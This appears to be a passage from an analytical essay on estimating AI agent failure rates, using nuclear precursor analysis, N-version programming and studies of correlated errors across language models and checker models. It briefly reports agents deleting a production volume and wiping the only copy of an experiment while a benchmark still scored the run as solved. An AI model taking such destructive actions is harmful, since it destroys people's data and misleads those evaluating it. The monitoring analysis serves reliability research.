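Five double failures is also more than most plants will ever have in one type of equipment. Analysts therefore pool reports from many plants and judge which reports apply to their own. They must also decide whether to count a double failure when the second pump was only damaged, or broke a week later. Engineers fix the causes they find, so the best-documented events are often the least likely to happen again in the same form. When there is too little data, analysts use a generic value, commonly 0.1.

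*The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes fault-tree software that handles known common causes without a β. The user defines a common cause, such as debris from a burst aircraft engine, and lists the faults it triggers. The software treats all other faults as independent, which is reasonable only if the user has thought of every important shared cause.

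β may be much higher for AI agents than for pumps. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a 90% overlap between two agents' failures, which gives a β of about 0.95 under the formula. Some of the double failures would have happened by chance, since each agent failed often, but the value is still far above 0.1.

### Turning near misses into a rate

When an accident needs several failures to coincide, some of them will coincide more often than all of them. If an accident needs three independent failures that each happen 1 time in 100, the first two will coincide about 100 times for every accident. Lewis and colleagues saw these partial failures as a great opportunity to learn from experience. After their review, the US nuclear regulator began a program to learn from them, called accident sequence precursor analysis.

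Plant owners must report certain faults and unplanned shutdowns to the regulator. Analysts pick out the serious ones and enter each into a risk model of the plant. They mark whatever failed as failed and leave the systems that worked at their usual failure rates, because those systems could also have failed. They then use the model to calculate the conditional probability of a core melt given the event. The regulator counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

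The same method covers faults that nobody needed to respond to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency coolant pump that is found to have been broken for some time. The analyst calculates the chance that an accident requiring the pump would have happened during that time.

Dividing the sum of the conditional probabilities by the number of reactor-years gives an estimated core-melt rate. The program's first results, published in 1982 and covering 1969 to 1979, gave an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the rate in the Rasmussen study.

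The sum depends heavily on a few severe events, and analysts can disagree about how likely those were to become core melts. Rasmussen's team estimated that the Browns Ferry fire had a 1 in 300 chance of becoming one, and the precursor program later estimated about 1 in 5. The largest US reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978. One such fire in that time adds about 1 core melt per 90,000 reactor-years if the chance was 1 in 300, and 1 per 1,500 if it was 1 in 5. The second rate is 13 times the total from all causes in the Rasmussen team's study.

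Lewis and colleagues explained how such a calculation can go wrong. The last four relief valves at Browns Ferry failed after five and a half hours because they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which ran out. Rasmussen's team treated this as a random failure time with an average of five and a half hours, which implies a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor needed them more. The panel noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 on the next. An analyst has to know why a failure happened when it did before treating its timing as random.

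Adding up precursors can also count the same accident twice. Suppose a core melts only if the plant loses outside power while a pump is broken. One analyst multiplies the rate of power losses by the chance that the pump is broken. Another multiplies the rate of pump failures by the chance of a power loss before someone repairs the pump. Both results are valid estimates of the same accident rate, so adding them doubles it. To avoid this, analysts have to choose one starting point for each path to an accident or subtract the overlap.

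### The operating record

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the Rasmussen rate would predict one core melt. There have been more, though the exact number depends on which accidents are counted.

| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years (rough) | Observed rate | Expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
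| Accidents worldwide (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 |
| Melted cores in those accidents | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |

The US row is the fairest test because the study covered only US water-cooled reactors. If the study's rate were right, the chance of at least one US accident by now would still be 22%, and the chance of three or more accidents worldwide would be about 8%. The record therefore suggests that the rate was too low, but it could still be right.

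The five melted cores look much worse for the study if reactors are assumed to melt independently, because the chance of five or more melting would then be about 0.4%. But three of the five were at Fukushima in 2011, where an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami flooded the emergency supplies. The plant's batteries could last up to eight hours, but restoring power took nine days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*. Fukushima should count as one accident when estimating how often such disasters happen and as three cores when estimating how much fuel melts, but the three are still not independent evidence.

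People also disagree about which reactors belong in the count. The study's estimate looks more accurate if Chernobyl is left out, because no US utility used its design, and less accurate if the partial melts in early experimental reactors are included. This disagreement predates all three accidents. Lewis and colleagues noted that the US Navy had about 2,000 reactor-years of experience, but questioned whether it applied to power plants. With 300 accident-free reactor-years, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 per reactor-year, and adding the Navy's lowers it to about 1 in 770.

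The industry defended the original figure. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper that compared the study with three sets of reactors, one of which included the Navy's, went further, concluding that the study's core-melt rate couldn't be an underestimate. That conclusion was too confident, because confirming a rate of 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, and engineers hadn't yet looked inside the core at Three Mile Island and seen how much of it had melted.

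### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The Rasmussen study used a general method called probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turn it into a procedure for general-purpose AI systems. The assessor searches for hazards using a taxonomy of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its environment lets it do. For each hazard, the assessor traces how the system could lead to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

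The probabilities come partly from tests, inspection of the model's internals and experience with comparable systems, and partly from theoretical scenarios and expert judgment. Because there is so little data, the assessor chooses a range, such as an order of magnitude, instead of an exact figure. Writing down the assumptions at least lets critics challenge them. The Lewis panel wanted something close to this when it asked for bounds and complained that nobody could follow the Rasmussen study's calculations.

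Wisakanto and colleagues account for dependence between failures mainly through pathways, which trace how one problem sets off or amplifies another. They don't think engineers can calculate an AI system's failure rate from its components, as they can for a power grid, because a neural network can't be split into parts with known failure rates and the system may fail in ways nobody has listed. This seems right for the model itself, but a company can still test the credentials and backups around it separately. It is harder to estimate how the agent's behaviour could make them fail together.

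Assessors who use bands still need to measure how much the failures depend on each other. If an assessor gives each of three steps a band that covers a factor of 10 and multiplies the bands, the result covers a factor of 1,000. It may still miss the true rate, because a modest common cause can move a joint rate by more than a factor of 10, as in the pump example. Setting one band for the whole pathway, based on conditional rates, would be safer than multiplying separate bands.

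Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, divides a workflow into stages and models the dependence between them. He links the stages with Markov chains, in which the chance of each next state depends on the current one, or with copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. Where AI data are missing, he borrows a distribution from something similar. For example, for an AI warehouse robot, he starts with figures for conventional robots and adds a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts choose that probability, and later data can correct it.

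Borrowing data can be sensible, and the Lewis panel defended the Rasmussen study for using human-error rates from outside the nuclear industry. But figures for similar robots describe one stage at a time, and a conjunctive failure depends on how often the stages fail together. If the analyst also has to guess the copula, which describes how the stages' failures depend on one another, that choice can determine the estimate, as the choice of average did for the control rods.

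### What logs of agent near misses would need

Precursor analysis could supply some of the missing joint data. Suppose a company logs 1,000 of the cleanup runs from the earlier example, and in 20 of them the agent is working on the wrong system with an over-broad credential, but no data are lost. At the fault tree's rates, the agent skips confirmation in 5% of such runs, and the backups are then gone 31.4% of the time, so each of the 20 runs had about a 1.6% chance of becoming a disaster. Adding those chances gives an expected 0.314 disasters per 1,000 runs, or 314 per million.

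The fault tree gave 79 in a million because it assumed that the two errors were independent and would coincide in only 5 of the 1,000 runs. The log's count of 20 reflects the dependence between them, even if nobody can explain it. Sampling error in that count gives a range of about 190 to 490 in a million, while 1,000 runs without a failure would have shown only that the rate was below 3,000 in a million. The estimate still takes the last two rates from the tree, so it could be badly wrong if agents on the wrong system skip more of their confirmations.

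For this to work, the log must include every run, or at least a count of all runs, not just the runs somebody reported. It must also record dangerous actions that a safeguard blocked. If PocketOS's token had been limited to managing web domains, the attempt to delete the production volume would have ended in a permission error that looked like thousands of harmless ones. An analyst could recognize the near miss only if the log showed what the agent was trying to delete and which system it thought it was on.

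The state of the other safeguards matters just as much. The analyst needs to know what the credential allowed, whether confirmation was on, and whether the backups would have survived and been usable. Few of these facts appear in a transcript of the agent's actions, and some may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The log should also record the model version, the prompt template and the source of the credential, so that 20 near misses from one faulty template aren't counted as 20 independent ones.

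An evaluator can replay an agent's near misses, whereas nobody could rerun the Browns Ferry fire to see how often the core melted. If a company saves the agent's context and a copy of its environment, the evaluator can resume each near miss from just before the confirmation step. Fifty continuations of each of the 20 runs would give 1,000 observations of whether the agent asks a person, though from only 20 situations. The agents would have made the first mistake themselves, so the evaluator wouldn't need to mislead them with a false label. The evaluator could also repeat the continuations when the company changes its model, but the new model might get into different kinds of trouble, and the evaluator would need new logs to find that out.

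## Separately built programs and models that make the same mistakes

Nuclear engineers can reduce common causes of failure by buying pumps from different manufacturers, and in the late 1970s software engineers began trying the same idea with programs. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the answer that most give. If three programs each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million. People who have one AI model check another's work hope for a similar gain.

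### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

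Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. The relative gap is much larger for groups of three or more programs, which failed together on 704 inputs, when independence predicts fewer than one.

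Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. Program 20's failure rate across all inputs was below 1 in 1,000.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Copying probably doesn't explain this, since the shared faults involved programs from both universities. The students seem to have found the same parts of the problem hard. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

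Even so, the published counts imply that a majority vote among three of the programs failed on about 37 inputs in a million on average, 19 times fewer than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed on about 1 in a million, more than 600 times fewer than a single program. Reliability also varied a lot between groups. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

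### The critics and the reply

The main critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In UCLA's own experiment with six programs, the researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Joseph added that Knight and Leveson shouldn't have counted every joint failure, because a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the faulty programs make similar errors.

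In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults can't show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, did include such a test, which also rejected independence.

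They replied to Joseph that a system also fails when it gives no answer but should have given one. They had also recounted the votes separately for each of a program's 241 yes-or-no results and got the same outcome. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, so the programs that outvoted a correct one were generally making the same error. Joseph's distinction still matters for AI agents, because an agent can often stop and ask a person when two answers differ, whereas a flight-control computer has to keep flying the aircraft.

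Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs. One experiment with students can't establish how dependent failures are in other systems, but it does show that having programmers work separately isn't enough to make their programs fail independently.

### Why independent authors fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that separately built programs can make the same mistakes just because some inputs are harder than others. Unlike the beta-factor model, its model does not require a cause that disables both parts.

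Of all the programs that people might write to a given specification, let θ(x) be the share that would fail on input x. This share measures how difficult x is. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.

Now pick a second program separately. On a particular input x, whether the first program fails has no effect on the chance that the second one does, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

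P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, the two programs will fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if their programmers share nothing except the problem.

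Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard. Half of all programs fail on any given hard input, and 1 in 100 fail on any other input. The average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.35% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or 2.5%, about seven times as often. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 5.9% to 43%.

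Adding more programs hardly helps here. Each program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, so a majority vote among any odd number of programs also fails on half of the hard inputs. The vote therefore fails on at least 5% of all inputs, however many programs take part. If each program instead has a 60% chance of failing on a hard input, adding programs eventually raises the failure rate. One program fails on 6.9% of all inputs, a vote among three fails on 6.5%, and a vote among seven fails on 7.1%. With a very large number of programs, the rate approaches 10%.

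Eckhardt and Lee also give a more favourable example, in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the rest cause at most a tenth of programs to fail. Even then, getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently.

The model explains the pattern but is hard to use for prediction. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating θ for a new specification would take many separately written programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that safety-critical systems need, because joint failures at those rates are too rare to observe.

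Part of this is easier with AI agents, because an evaluator can run the same agent many times on each of several hundred tasks. Among pairs of runs on the same task, the share in which both fail directly estimates E[θ²]. But this estimate applies only to that agent and those tasks, and other tasks may be hard for a different model.

### Making the hard inputs different

Having different hard inputs is the main advantage of using different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to programs developed in deliberately different ways, for example in different programming languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

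P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to produce programs that fail on the same inputs, but unlike a variance, it can be negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose both methods have the failure rates from the example above, but their hard tenths don't overlap. Two programs, one from each method, then fail together on 0.11% of inputs, less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent. If the hard tenths are the same, they fail together on 2.5% of inputs, as before. Each program fails on 5.9% of inputs in both cases, so testing the programs separately wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

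It is much harder to know whether a given difference in method will change which inputs are hard. A new programming language may prevent some coding slips, but it won't help a programmer who has misunderstood the geometry. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software on its A320 family. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

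The same formula applies to two different errors in one agent run. The covariance is positive if both errors are more common on confusing tasks.

### Different language models, same wrong answers

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Language models have cut that cost, and the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the same inputs could easily be hard for all of them.

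*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%.

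Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies, which makes two good models less useful for checking each other. This may be partly because accurate models get the easy questions right, so the questions they still miss are ones where a particular wrong answer is plausible.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure that doesn't depend on both models being wrong. It starts from the probability that two models would choose the same option, and compares this with the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy:

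similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time if they were independent. If they agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum.

The researchers then had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this is because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama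 model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right to the Qwen model's 41%.

Kim and colleagues found that a judge that relies on its own answers overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### Failing together without agreeing

If two models get the same question wrong but give different answers, anyone comparing the answers would notice that something was wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, the comparison makes that answer look more trustworthy.

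Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, and both are wrong on 10% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 6% of all questions get a shared wrong answer that comparing the models' answers can't detect. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, the figure would be 1.3%. To calculate the 6%, an evaluator needs both the rate at which the models fail together and the rate at which they then agree. Kim and colleagues' 60% is only the second rate, so it isn't enough to estimate how many errors a comparison of two models would miss.

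*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model in a group fails on the same question, even if their wrong answers differ. This rate limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of the models' answers, because when all the models are wrong, any pick is wrong. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed together 5.2% of the time. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, with a 95% range of 3.0% to 8.1%, but the gap supports the earlier point that rates for pairs don't determine the rate for a larger group.

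The format of a question greatly affects how often models all fail on it. Chen gave a group of models 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When 79 of the questions were asked without options, all the models failed on 10. If there are only a few options, some model in a large group will usually pick the right one, perhaps by guessing. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so a low joint failure rate on a multiple-choice benchmark is weak evidence that they will rarely fail together.

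A majority vote among models can be wrong far more often than all the models are wrong at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of 15 models, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option could win the vote.

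Chen's results for small panels are similar. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was less accurate than the group's best member by an average of 10 percentage points on a hard benchmark and 2 on an easier mix. This is partly because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, a panel of different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than repeated samples from the best one. So diversity can help, but only if the other models are nearly as accurate as the best one.

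The limit that Eckhardt and Lee described also applies to larger panels. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if all pairs of models have the same positive correlation, under a standard statistical model of dependence, a panel's error rate cannot fall below a certain level, however many models it has and however their answers are combined. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much independent information as two independent votes.

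Copies of the same model are even less independent than different models. In Chen's comparison, the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated samples from one model and 0.42 for the different models. At the higher correlation, ten runs of the same task carry about as much information as 1.2 independent runs, using the correction given earlier for repeated templates. Many copies of a model also acted alike in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, which is another reason not to treat parallel runs as independent trials.

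### A second model that checks the agent

Many companies would rather have a second model review an agent's actions than have several agents vote. By the chain rule, the rate of harmful actions carried out is the rate at which the agent proposes them times the second model's miss rate on that agent's errors. A miss rate measured on a benchmark of other errors may be very different. In the Eckhardt and Lee example, the second program failed on 5.9% of all inputs but on 43% of those where the first had failed.

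Suppose a company adds a checker to the cleanup example, where the fault tree gave 79 disasters per million runs. If the checker misses 5% of dangerous deletions in a benchmark, multiplying gives about 4 disasters per million. But suppose the agent usually mistakes production for a test system because the database has a misleading name. A checker that reads the same name may miss half of these deletions, which would make the rate about 39 per million.

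Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler case in which two models judge the same list of claims. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 10% and 5%, independence gives 0.5%. A correlation of 0.25 raises this to 2.1%, and the Fréchet ceiling is 5%.

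Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of claims, using either the models' answers or probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than its family.

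That conclusion may not hold for rare errors. The individual error rates in the tests were high, so p₁p₂ made up about half of the joint error rate. If two models each make a particular error 1 time in 1,000, p₁p₂ is 1 in a million, and a correlation of 0.25 raises the joint rate to about 250 in a million. Almost all of the joint rate then comes from the correlation, and reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared errors by more than a quarter. Nobody knows whether correlations stay the same when errors are that rare, but their small effect at a 10% error rate is not a good reason to ignore them.

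Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A company could ask its agent and its checker separately whether a database is a production system and whether it is a test system. However, the method can't detect wrong answers that are consistent, such as when a misleading name leads both models to say that a production database is a test system and not a production system.

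To measure the miss rate directly, the company needs to collect the agent's own errors. At the cleanup example's rate of 1 in 20, about 4,000 test runs would produce 200 in which the agent proposes to delete the wrong system. If the checker stops all 200, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate on such errors below 1.5%. The company should also count how many harmless actions the checker blocks, because a checker that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

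Even this doesn't directly measure how well the checker works when all the mistakes coincide. In the cleanup example, only about 1 of the 4,000 runs would combine the wrong system with an over-broad credential and a skipped confirmation. The evaluator would have to assume that the checker catches errors at least as well in such runs as in ordinary wrong-system runs. If a misleading name contributes to all of the mistakes, the checker may well do worse.

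The company can reduce the risk by giving the checker different information. Aircraft designers similarly install instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical principles, an approach Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. The checker could query the cloud provider's usage records to see whether any customer has used the database in the past day, instead of reading the agent's transcript. Ordinary code can do this without a language model. The check might still fail, for instance if the records are out of date, but a misleading database name wouldn't affect it.

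## A running-sum test of how one mistake leads to the next

A misleading database name can cause several mistakes at once, but one mistake can also lead directly to another. An agent's earlier actions and answers stay in its context, the text it reads before each new step, so a mistake at step 10 is part of what it reads at step 11. If this makes further mistakes more likely, the conditional rates in the chain rule will be higher than the plain rates, even if every step is equally hard.

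In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how one mistake leads to the next with a simple task. They gave a language model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the model should answer 88 and then 57. It had to answer without writing out any working. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and the hundredth turn involves the same kind of lookup and addition as the first.

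Suppose the model gets each turn right with the same probability p, independently of the other turns. It then completes H turns without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the length of run that the model can manage at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per turn, the model has a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 turns. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes the run ten times as long, which is why Sinha and colleagues think tests of short tasks can hide progress.

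They ran the task on models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the formula, its accuracy was at most 95.5% per turn, so it can't have stayed at the first-turn level.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, by whether the model correctly updated the total it had last reported, so a wrong total at turn 5 didn't automatically make turn 6 wrong. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. The same models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly for a long time, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total.

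### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a history of only correct answers, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length matters. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They chose the errors themselves, so harder words in some runs can't explain the result. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct answers, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. One possible reason is that language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely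 continuation of a series of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because until then the history contains only correct answers. It therefore has no effect on the chance of a perfect run, but it does affect what happens after the first mistake, which matters more for a failure that needs several.

Reasoning models released in 2025, which write out their thinking before answering, didn't show the effect. Sinha and colleagues tested the reasoning versions of Qwen3, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, and their earlier reasoning didn't stay in the context. They also didn't refer back to their previous totals. That is a good strategy here because the context still contains every word the model has received,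 so it can work out the sum again, but an agent that has already changed a database can't start again so easily.

Some simpler remedies worked less well. Showing ordinary models only the most recent turns improved their accuracy, but this works only for tasks where older information doesn't matter. Asking models to check their previous total before each update gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking.

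### Measurements on newer models and agents

The 2026 evidence is more mixed. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can lead a model into mistakes on problems it would otherwise answer confidently. It measured how each model's accuracy on spatial reasoning problems correlated with its accuracy on the same problems when the context included two earlier wrong answers. The correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low correlation means that the wrong answers reduced accuracy even on problems the model usually got right. The last two models seem more robust on this measure, but a correlation doesn't show how far their accuracy fell.

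The running-sum test also leaves out the environment, so correcting the history removes the mistake completely. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) distinguishes an agent's record of a mistake from the mistake's lasting effect. If an agent has overwritten a configuration file, deleting that action from its history leaves the file overwritten and removes the agent's best clue about what went wrong.

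Past errors can also help an agent. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied agents that had already recovered from one error in a run. They recovered from 56.8% of later errors overall, 76.0% of those of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. These rates may partly reflect easier tasks, where an agent is more likely to recover both times, but easier tasks wouldn't readily explain why recovery was so much more common for errors of the same type.

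The largest of these studies is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contains 2,518 runs of agents doing software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis, with models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. People located the mistakes, and a language model sorted 6,967 of them into 78 types.

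In software engineering, the agents made a mistake on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and on 40.4% of steps that followed a mistake. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The chain rule uses conditional rates like these, but these rates cover mistakes of every type, and the cleanup disaster requires particular ones.

Whether an agent recovered from a first mistake depended mostly on its environment. Software-engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time, although in 76% of cases they didn't notice the error through their own reasoning. A failing test or an error message often revealed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes, but solved the task only 19% of the time. An agent that deletes the wrong database is in a worse position than either group, because the command runs normally without an error message.

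In one of these runs, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved, so counting failed tasks would have missed the damage.

### The hazard and the chance of recovery

The hazard at a given step is the probability that a run first fails there, given that it hasn't failed before. If the hazard at step t is λₜ, the chance of getting through N steps without failing is

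S(N) = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_N)

This is the chain rule again, so it holds however the steps depend on each other. A constant hazard of 1% gives the formula from the running-sum task. But Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an evaluator can estimate the hazard at a late step only from the runs that reach it. At a constant 1% hazard, only about 37 of every 100 runs remain after 100 steps.

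What counts as a failure makes a large difference. If any mistake counts, the hazard describes how often a flawless run goes wrong. If only the lost database counts, a run can contain a mistake for many steps and still recover. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, model the second case with three states. A run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step:

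- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, or stays contaminated
- a failed run stays failed.

In the cleanup example, a run might become contaminated when the agent mistakes production for a test system. It recovers if the agent notices the mistake and fails if the agent deletes the data first.

Wang and colleagues use q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as an illustration. Without recovery, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance of recovery at each contaminated step, about 64% survive. The agent makes the first mistake and turns it into a failure at the same rates in both cases.

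| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Average time contaminated | Contaminations that end in failure, eventually | Runs surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 100% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 10 steps | 50% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 3.3 steps | 17% | 64% |

The second and third columns come from 1/(r + b) and b/(r + b). Recovery helps because it shortens the time in which a second mistake can do damage. Even a 5% chance of recovery raises survival to 31%, about as much as halving the rate of first mistakes to 1.5% would.

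The hazard in this model starts at zero, because a clean run can't fail on its next step. It rises at first as more of the surviving runs become contaminated, and without recovery it approaches 3%. An evaluator who tested only short runs would therefore underestimate the failure rate per step in long ones.

The model also assumes that a run contaminated for 50 steps is as likely to recover as one that has just gone wrong. That seems doubtful, since Rahman and colleagues found that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. Suppose 40% of contaminations can never be reversed and the agent has a 42% chance per step of reversing the others. The average chance of recovery per step still starts at about 25%, but 46% of contaminations now end in failure instead of 17%.

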